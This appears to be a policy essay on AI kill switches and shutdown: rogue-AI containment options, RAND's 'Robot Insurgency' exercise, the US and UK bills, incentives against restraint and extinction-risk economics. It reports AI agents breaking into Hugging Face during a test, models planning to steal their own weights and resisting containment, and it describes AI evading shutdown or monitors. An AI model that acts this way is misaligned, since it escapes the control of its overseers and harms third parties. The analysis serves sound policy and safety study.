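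Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to work together. But engineers built the internet to survive failures, and it has few central points to switch off. To shut it down, the United States would probably need help from many foreign companies and governments, and some connections would survive anyway. Banks, factories, emergency services and armed forces would lose systems they depend on. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to find and remove every copy without the internet to organise the search.

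The remaining option is to fight the AI with specialised AI. What Vermeer calls "digital vermin" would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. Another type, "hunter/killer" AI, would look for the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thought such tools were more likely to work than the other two options and would do less damage to infrastructure, but they are highly speculative. A hunter might be too weak to win if humans controlled it strictly, but giving it more freedom might turn it into a second rogue AI. The hunter's greatest advantage would be legitimate access to whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power.

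Vermeer concluded that existing tools are unlikely to work against an AI that has already spread worldwide, even if the authorities were certain of the threat and accepted great damage. He recommended prevention above all, along with planning and international coordination before any crisis.

These findings apply to a country acting alone with little warning. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, and noted that governments that had planned together would have more options. Because AI hardware is concentrated in a few companies, a coordinated shutdown could deprive an AI of most of the machines it could run on, unless it was small enough for a gaming computer.

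### Finding out who is attacking

A government may have to respond to an attack before it knows who is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants played senior American security officials advising the president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. This makes sense, since the United States might threaten China if China had launched the attack, but might need its help to shut down servers there if the agents were acting alone.

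Many participants thought present capabilities would be inadequate. They said that if a rogue AI was behind the attack, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so widely. They prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan made in advance. The exercise is useful evidence of how officials might reason, but weaker evidence of how a real attack would go, because its designers decided how far the agents had spread.

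A company can lock an intruder out of its own systems without identifying it. Hugging Face shut out its attackers in July before it knew whose agents they were. Attribution matters more when a government wants a developer to stop a model, because the government has to know which model to stop.

### The American bills

No American law guarantees that a developer can shut down its own models. On 23 July 2026 the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives to change this. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and would apply to companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Each company would have to be able to suspend a single account, cut off every user and shut the system down. Officials writing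 the detailed rules would also consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving an essential service to a backup.

After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, so 25 days of defiance could cost $500 million, the yearly revenue at which the law starts to apply. The company would have to preserve the weights, which would make a mistaken shutdown easier to reverse and keep evidence for investigators.

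*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, includes an economic argument from Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill. Beall says that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that developers who can stop their agents will win customers that their rivals can't.

As drafted, the bill's emergency power might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in or the June suspension of Anthropic's models, although Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both. The bill excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A lawyer could argue that the test was no longer structured once it reached another company's servers, but the wording doesn't settle this. The bill's triggers are an AI that interferes with a shutdown,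 hides its actions from a monitor, pursues goals that nobody intended, or causes unintended harm that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. Fable 5, which found software flaws because a user asked it to, does not clearly meet any of these.

An opinion article in CyberScoop makes a broader objection, calling the proposed switches a backdoor, meaning a deliberate weakness that attackers will try to exploit and defenders will struggle to protect. Its main example is the Clipper chip, a 1990s device that encrypted calls but let the American government listen in. A researcher soon found a serious flaw in it. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further and argues that a compulsory switch would itself cause a disaster.

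This objection is much stronger against chips that obey an outside signal than against the House bill, which leaves the switch with the company that already runs the model. Anthropic suspended its models in June without needing a new backdoor. Still, an intruder who took over a company's switch could do more damage as more hospitals and banks came to rely on the model, so companies should protect the switch as carefully as they protect the weights.

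In September an Anthropic researcher resigned over existential risk, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, then suggested that kill switches might have to be mandatory. The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton doubted a switch would work in the long run. Clark and Hinton could both be right, since a switch may be worth having for today's systems even if it would fail against much more capable ones.

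On 16 September the Republican senator John Kennedy tried to rush his AI Emergency Button Act through the Senate (Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). He asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects, and another Republican, Rand Paul, objected (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026). The failure is weak evidence of how a full vote would have gone, but the bill had poor prospects anyway. A day earlier, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected neither this bill nor two rival AI bills to advance.

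Paul wanted more facts first and asked whether every search engine or drug-prescription tool would need a switch. Kennedy had aimed his bill at four large companies, and the thresholds in the House bill would exempt most small developers. But a prescription tool built on one of the largest models would stop working if that model were switched off, so it is fair to ask which services would be affected.

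Senators were also negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty to avoid catastrophic risks and let federal authorities ask a court to block a dangerous model. That would be a slower way to stop a model, but a judge would examine the evidence first.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. President Trump had threatened before the elections to veto anything they passed, but Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, thought he might have to reconsider, because AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties often agree. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to approve shutdown powers before its new members take their seats in January.

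### Britain's refusal

A proposed amendment named after the Labour MP Alex Sobel would let British ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems inside them, in an emergency. Its supporters had in mind catastrophic risks to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers as a "vital safety net".

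The government had rejected these calls by 14 September, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). The title comes from the argument that a British switch would not stop superintelligent systems built in the United States. Ministers can't close data centres abroad, which is a good reason not to rely on a British switch alone. The argument is weaker as a case against having any switch, because an AI that attacked British hospitals might be running in a British data centre.

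Because Britain depends on foreign companies, a foreign government can also cut off AI that people in Britain use. When Anthropic suspended its models in June because of an American order, British users lost access too, and a British law on kill switches would not have prevented this. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* argues that British firms need to rely less on foreign technology.

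### Who decides, and on what evidence?

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that the current proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

The House bill puts the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and requires a report to Congress after each order. The British amendment would give the power to a minister. Either arrangement is faster than going through a court, but a government could misuse the power to punish a company it disliked, and a right of appeal would help only after the company had lost its customers for some days.

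What to shut off and how much evidence to require are closely connected. Let p be the probability that an alarm is genuine, L the loss that a genuine emergency would cause, s the chance that the shutdown would prevent this loss, and C the cost of shutting down. A shutdown is worth its cost if p × s × L is larger than C, which means that

p > C / (s × L)

The table applies this to three invented cases.

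| Action | Cost (C) | Loss at stake (L) | Chance of success (s) | Probability needed (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent | $1,000 | $10 million | 0.99 | 0.01% |
| Close a data centre for a day | $50 million | $1 billion | 0.9 | 6% |
| Shut down the internet | $1 trillion | $10 trillion | 0.2 | 50% |

Pausing a single agent on slight suspicion makes sense even if nearly all alarms are false, which is a good argument for OpenAI's 30-minute rule. Officials would need much stronger evidence to shut down the internet, partly because the attempt would probably fail. If extinction were at stake, L would be so large that even weak evidence might seem to justify drastic action, but C would be enormous too, and nobody has a reliable estimate of s. Exploding nuclear weapons in space, for example, could itself start a catastrophic war.

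Officials are unlikely to make such a calculation well during an attack. Nitzberg points out that people may have to decide before they have all the information. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, argues that companies must decide in advance how to respond, and that without the right policies "they have no prayer". A company could, for example, authorise junior staff to pause any agent but require senior approval to withdraw a model.

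Vermeer thinks local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far, while a worldwide shutdown would be "an almost impossible thing to do". The evidence mostly supports him, with two qualifications. Unplugging a cable is easy, but someone has to know there is a reason to do it, and in July OpenAI did not. Distance is also less of an obstacle than the number of owners, since Anthropic alone could withdraw its two models worldwide in June. An off switch is therefore most useful early, while a dangerous model still has a single owner. But the evidence of danger is often weakest then, and the owner has commercial reasons to keep the model running.

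## Why profitable technologies are hard to give up

An off switch does little good if using it would lose its owner money. RAND's Michael Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where a company could easily build one. A company that shuts down its model loses business and gives competitors a chance to overtake it. Makers of other profitable technologies have faced similar losses, and people have given up only some of those technologies.

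### Early benefits and shared risks

Suppose a company worth $50 billion makes $1 billion a year from a product that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of doing $100 trillion of damage, almost as much as the whole world produces in a year. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, ten times the profit. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 million a year. Owners who cared only about money would keep selling the product.

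They would probably also come to believe that the product was safe, since the company has a 99.5 per cent chance of getting through 50 years without a disaster. Meanwhile the company earns profits every year, and the shareholders, employees and customers who know they benefit will defend the product. The people a disaster would kill can't identify themselves in advance, and some have not been born.

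*Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accuses AI companies of explaining away evidence of danger. It argues that when companies saw models planning to steal their own weights, they decided that the models were too incompetent to succeed or that the tests were too contrived to matter. The companies are sometimes right, because many tests are contrived. But Anthropic at first attributed its models' break-ins mainly to operational failures and found misalignment only on a second look, so a company's first explanation may often be the more comfortable one.

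As Collingridge observed, people also come to rely on a technology, which makes it harder to give up. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, expects this dependence to grow as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life. Restraint would then do obvious and immediate harm, even if carrying on were more dangerous. Barnett also expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, and notes that the people who run them tend to be the strongest believers in the benefits of advanced AI. He classes dependence as difficult to reverse and the companies' influence as reversible.

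Some of the harm from AI does fall early, and on the people who profit. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, lists recent accidents in which agents wiped companies' code or leaked sensitive information. In a survey of companies that already use AI, only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Jackson argues that companies and countries that handle such accidents well could overtake those that adopted AI first, because long-run success depends on the benefits minus the damage. This gives companies a selfish reason to prevent accidents that hurt them, but it gives the $50 billion company in the example hardly any reason to prevent its $100 trillion disaster.

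### Four cases

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from the sun's ultraviolet rays. The industry resisted restrictions for years. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, under which the world has since phased out about 99 per cent of ozone-destroying substances. CFCs accounted for only about 2 per cent of revenue at DuPont, the largest producer, and the company could hope to sell the replacements. Households did not have to give up refrigerators. Many of the replacements were powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

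Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and every country burns them. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous climate change, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than 60 per cent. Stopping all at once would itself be a catastrophe. Factories use natural gas to make nitrogen fertiliser, for example, and without that fertiliser farmers could feed only about half the world's population. Solar panels and batteries can now replace fossil fuels for many purposes, and they spread fastest where they are cheaper.

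Human cloning became a realistic prospect in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Dozens of countries banned cloning babies, and nobody has shown that they have produced one. Hardly anyone stood to gain much, because infertile couples already had other treatments. The harm would also have come early and to identifiable people. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, so a clinic that tried to clone humans would have had to answer to its own patients for many failed pregnancies.

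The restraint on altering human reproduction has not been perfect. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, despite wide agreement among scientists that nobody should attempt this yet, and later went to prison. Unlike one such breach, a single release of a mirror bacterium might threaten humanity.

### Mirror life

Thirty-eight scientists warned in 2024 about mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing life, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. Several of them were among the people best able to build such an organism. The biologist Kate Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the work.

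Nobody has built a mirror cell yet, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) says scientists might be able to in the next 10 to 30 years. The synthetic biologist John Glass said in 2025 that nearly everyone now agrees building one would be a very bad idea. But preventing it is harder than this agreement suggests, as *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) explains. Mirror molecules are not alive and could lead to better medicines, partly because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. Some of the tools for making large mirror molecules would also be steps towards a mirror cell, so scientists have to decide which research to stop. Some scientists were still pushing in June for a ban or heavy restrictions, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026).

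Mirror life is the most encouraging of the four cases because scientists acted on a theoretical argument without waiting for an accident. It was also the easiest to give up. Nobody sells mirror bacteria or depends on them, and the medical benefits may be available without them. Restraint will be harder to maintain if building a mirror cell becomes cheap or a company finds a profitable use for one.

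### Do the cases support the explanation?

These four well-known cases fit the idea that people give up a technology more easily when few of them profit from it and a substitute exists, but they prove little. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people underestimate how often restraint has worked because they forget the weapons that nobody built. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up weapons designed to spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed.

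It is hard to tell restraint from a lack of interest. Maas concedes that the motives are often unclear, and some of his examples are unconvincing. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring, but poor batteries would explain it at least as well.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts only cases where someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated, and names CFCs and human genetic engineering only as plausible cases still to be studied.

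One of the three is cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that this could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and would cost about a thousandth as much, yet no country does it. Climate scientists and campaigners have prevented even small experiments, and people cite the lack of experiments as a reason not to go ahead. The taboo on research was strong but depended on a few respected people. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

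In a human challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Ethics boards and regulators have usually been reluctant to allow them. People blame regulators for approving a trial that goes wrong but seldom for delaying a vaccine through caution.

The third case is nuclear power, which Italy banned and Germany decided to abandon after the Fukushima accident of 2011. In the United States, safety rules have made new plants about ten times as expensive to build. Nuclear power already had paying customers, so it is the best evidence that people can give up a technology they use. But those customers could get electricity from other sources, and France kept its reactors.

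These cases show that whether people pursue a technology depends less on its total benefit than on the benefit to whoever makes the decision. A country that cooled the planet could not charge other countries for it, and a vaccine company might have earned little more by finishing a month sooner. AI Impacts considers this the main reason to doubt that its cases show much resistance to temptation. The challenge trials also suggest that one remedy is to give the decision to people who don't share in the profits, although they can be too cautious.

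| Technology | Who profits | Substitute | Who would have to stop | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | A few dozen chemical companies | Other gases | Those companies and their customers | Almost entirely phased out |
| Fossil fuels | Producers and nearly all users | Partial but improving | Every country | Still the main source of energy |
| Human cloning | Hardly anyone | Other fertility treatments | Clinics and laboratories | No confirmed case |
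| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Mirror molecules made without living cells | A small number of laboratories | Not built |
| Sunlight reflection | Many countries, but nobody can charge for it | Cutting emissions | Any country with suitable aircraft | No country does it |
| Nuclear power | Power companies and their customers | Other sources of electricity | Each country separately | Some countries have given it up |
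| AI | Developers, chip makers, cloud companies and users | Human work, or a rival's model | A few leading developers and everyone with an open-weight model | Growing fast |

AI has few of the features that helped in the successful cases. Maas thinks restraint came more easily when a technology took a long time to develop without making money, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI companies earn money from every new model. AI Impacts adds that many people have already built careers on AI, and that a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. Even restricting AI as much as nuclear power might not be enough. Two reactors are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a partial ban on reactors removes part of the risk, but a single very capable AI system might endanger everyone.

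### What AI is worth so far

The economic case for AI still rests mostly on future benefits. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that the boom in data-centre construction had raised US output by only about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026, because about three-quarters of the extra investment went on imports. Adding the boom in share prices brought the total to about 0.6 per cent, or some $200 billion a year. If both booms ended, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which is far from a recession.

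Furman warns that this is only one model, and his figures leave out any improvement in productivity, though he sees only small and debatable signs of one. Economists at the Federal Reserve reached a similar view in an analysis they mostly finished in June. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that adoption is growing quickly, but most companies use AI very little or not at all.

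The United States as a whole could therefore give up AI far more easily than oil, but the companies behind the boom could not easily give it up. Spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, and Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63 per cent of US output a year. Investors will get that money back only if AI earns far more than it does today.

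When AI companies borrow, the possible losses spread to people who never chose to invest in AI. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI debt was adding to risks in the global financial system, according to Reuters. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. A government that wanted to halt AI development would have to consider the pension funds and insurers that lend to these companies, as well as the companies themselves.

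### What happens when a service stops

More than a billion people now use AI, and a failure of ordinary cloud computing gives some idea of how a sudden shutdown might affect them. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted banks, messaging apps and government websites around the world for about 15 hours. People submitted more than 17 million reports of problems to the website Downdetector. Most of the affected services had nothing to do with AI, but they depended on the kind of data centre that a government might cut off to stop an AI. Amazon's engineers were trying to restore service as fast as they could, whereas a deliberate shutdown might last for weeks.

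People can object to losing a model even when a newer one replaces it. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm manner, and some compared its removal to losing a friend. Within about a day the company promised to bring it back for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

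The protest delayed the change by about six months. OpenAI faced no safety emergency that would have given it a reason to refuse, so the episode is weak evidence of how a company would respond to complaints during one. It shows that a fairly small group of users can get a quick reversal when the company has little to lose by agreeing. It also shows that a model is much easier to withdraw when another can replace it. Customers of a dangerous model could usually move to a competitor, but if governments stopped all advanced AI, the only substitute would be people who still knew how to do the work.

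### The pressure to slow down

Some of the people who profit most from AI, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now say that it is moving too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the rate at which companies make models more capable: AI had begun to speed up AI development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a lasting botnet. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

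Amodei wants training to continue, but he proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

A simple example shows why the other steps need cooperation. Suppose two companies can each gain 3 by racing ahead, but each company that races imposes an expected loss of 2 on itself and on the other.

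| | The other company races | The other company slows down |
|---|---|---|
| A company that races gets | −1 | 1 |
| A company that slows down gets | −2 | 0 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. Yet each loses 1 if both race and nothing if both slow down. Companies in this position can sincerely ask for a law that slows everyone down while continuing to race until they get one. The calculation also leaves out everyone else, who would share the losses but not the gains.

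Events since September fit this pattern fairly well. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But in November an outside group concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026). Later that month Amodei announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security (*Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*, Slashdot, 2026). The delay was a real sacrifice that no law required, but it was short. If METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 30 per cent in six weeks.

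Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that researchers had struggled to contain those models in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They are anonymous, so outsiders can't check their accounts. But employees who own shares would probably lose money from a halt, which makes their warnings more credible.

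OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. One option under discussion is to keep the strongest models for internal use. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but Anthropic pointed out that it doesn't make a model safe. The companies also wouldn't be giving the technology up, because they could still use the models for research and sell the results. An unreleased version of Claude has already produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

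The public also favours a slower pace. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Such polls suggest to politicians that restraint might be popular, but they don't measure what people would give up for it, and many people who worry about climate change still drive to work.

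To make restraint less painful, Barnett proposes that governments forbid the training of models above a certain size but let people keep using existing ones. This would spare users most of the harm, since a hospital, for example, could keep its diagnostic software. The losses would fall mainly on investors who had bet on further progress, and they have the money and motive to oppose such a rule. The rule would also have to take effect before anyone trained a model that was too dangerous to run. Otherwise companies would have to stop using that model too, and other countries could not be sure that every copy had been deleted.

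## How much risk of extinction economic growth could justify

People can care about a benefit and still refuse to risk much for it. Most drivers want to get home quickly, but few would drive at 200 kilometres an hour to save ten minutes. Writing in Scientific American, Michael Vermeer opposed a shutdown of AI because it "makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits of AI". Testing that claim requires knowing how large the benefits are, how likely extinction is, and how much people value being richer compared with being alive.

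### Jones's rule for when to stop

The Stanford economist Charles Jones combines all of these in a simple model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024). People use a powerful AI for T years and then stop. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g and has a probability d of killing everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that survivors then stay at their new level of consumption for ever.

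Let c be consumption per person and u(c) the well-being it brings, which economists call utility. Death counts as zero. After T years humanity has survived with probability e<sup>−dT</sup>, and consumption has grown by a factor of e<sup>gT</sup>. One more year of use has a benefit and a cost:

- Consumption rises by g × c. If u′(c) is the value of one extra unit of consumption, the gain is g × c × u′(c).
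- Everyone loses everything with probability d, so the expected loss is d × u(c).

People should stop when the loss catches up with the gain. Dividing both by c × u′(c) gives

g = d × v, where v = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American regulators typically value preventing one death at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000. So v is about 6 today, and AI is worth starting only if g is more than six times d.

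Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years. On that assumption, people should not use AI at all if the yearly risk of extinction is above 1.67 per cent. If the risk is lower, they should use it until v has risen far enough. v rises because each extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer, while being alive matters at least as much as before.

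How fast v rises with consumption depends on the utility function. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and v rises by 1 each time consumption grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If d is 1 per cent, people should stop when v reaches 10. For v to rise from 6 to 10, consumption has to grow by a factor of e<sup>4</sup>, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10 per cent growth. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about one in three. The table includes the two values of d that Jones used and two others.

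| Yearly risk of extinction (d) | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 1.2 million-fold | 50% |
| 1% | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1.5% | 7 | Nearly twofold | 10% |
| 2% | 0 | None | 0% |

Jones chose his values of d as illustrations, and the answer changes from a huge gamble to no gamble at all as d rises from 1 to 2 per cent. The total chance of extinction is also highest when AI is safest, because people go on using a safer AI for much longer. And the one in three gamble brings a surprisingly small gain. Under logarithmic utility, well-being rises from 6 to 10 if humanity survives, but the chance of survival is two in three, so the expected value is 6.7, a gain of about 12 per cent.

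Vermeer's claim fails in this model because, at a yearly risk of 2 per cent, people should give up growth of 10 per cent a year, however much they would enjoy it. His conclusion could still be right if the risk is low. Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from AI in a century is about 0.1 per cent a year, well under Jones's limit of 1.67 per cent.

### Risk aversion and longer lives

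Economists use a number called risk aversion, or γ (gamma), to describe how fast extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic utility is the case where γ is 1. If γ is above 1, no amount of money can raise well-being past a fixed limit. With Jones's numbers and a γ of 2, well-being is 6 today and would be 7 with infinite wealth.

A higher γ makes people far more careful. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 per cent and γ is 2, they should use the AI for only four and a half years, during which consumption rises by 57 per cent and the cumulative chance of extinction reaches 4 per cent. A γ of 3 roughly halves those figures.

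Rich and poor people should also disagree about AI, even if they have the same γ. With a γ of 2, someone who consumes half the average has a v of 2.5 and should accept a yearly risk of up to 4 per cent for growth of 10 per cent. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and should accept at most about 0.8 per cent for the same growth.

The simple model leaves out medical progress and any growth without AI, and the second omission overstates AI's benefit. Jones's second model includes both. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Adopting AI brings a single, immediate risk of extinction. The table shows the largest risk worth taking. "Half the deaths" means that AI also cuts the yearly death rate to 0.5 per cent, raising life expectancy to 200 years.

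| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite wealth and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With a γ of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because wealth can raise well-being only up to a limit. A longer life justifies a large risk because that limit doesn't apply to extra years of life, which Jones measures in the same units as the years that extinction would take away.

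Patience strengthens both effects. If people care nearly as much about the distant future as about the present, the risk worth taking for wealth alone falls towards zero, since they have a longer future to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the risk worth taking rises above 90 per cent.

That last result depends on treating extinction as no worse than the sum of the individual deaths. In Jones's model, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, and that this would lower the acceptable risk.

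### Why two economic models disagree

Growiec and Prettner reached a far more cautious answer to a similar question in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, revised April 2026). They compare a world whose economy keeps growing at 1.75 per cent a year with one in which AI takes over the economy. In the second world, growth rises to as much as 30 or 40 per cent a year if the AI's goals match human ones, and everyone dies at once if they don't.

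At growth of 30 per cent and a γ of 1.5, which they think fits most of the evidence on how people behave, the largest acceptable risk is 0.28 per cent. With a γ of 2 it is about 0.001 per cent, thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9 per cent. With logarithmic utility it is about 45 per cent, which is fairly close to Jones's figure for that case.

Most of the gap comes from the value each paper gives to life. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, because regulators use a similar figure. Growiec and Prettner set well-being at zero at the lowest consumption a person can survive on, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At a γ of 1.5, a year of life is then worth over 400 years of consumption, and hardly anyone behaves as if that were true. Using Jones's value of 6 in the same calculation raises the acceptable risk from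 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that almost no risk is acceptable therefore depends mainly on the value they give to life, and only partly on a realistic degree of risk aversion.

Two of their other points are stronger. First, the danger may grow along with the economy. If the risk rises steadily as societies become richer and more automated, and nobody acts to reduce it, then at a γ of 1.5 a benevolent planner should never hand the economy over to AI. Second, no benevolent planner exists. A few political leaders and company heads will probably make the decision, and Growiec and Prettner think such people are unusually willing to take risks.

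Growth could also make people safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that a richer society spends a larger share of its income on safety, much as a richer family spends more on health. The most dangerous period would then be when people can build deadly technologies but cannot yet afford to guard against them, and faster growth might shorten that period. This argument assumes that people stay in charge and choose to spend money on safety. It would not apply to an economy run by AI systems whose fixed goals took no account of the danger.

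### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Even if companies are going to build advanced AI anyway, people can pay to make it less dangerous. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the Covid pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output, mostly by cutting back on economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. A 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone would be about three times as large a risk for each person. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than US annual output per person, about $85,000.

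Covid is an imperfect guide because, as Jones notes, the pandemic was short and nobody knows whether 4 per cent was the right amount to give up. People also knew that staying at home would protect them, but the safety gained from a billion dollars of AI research is unknown.

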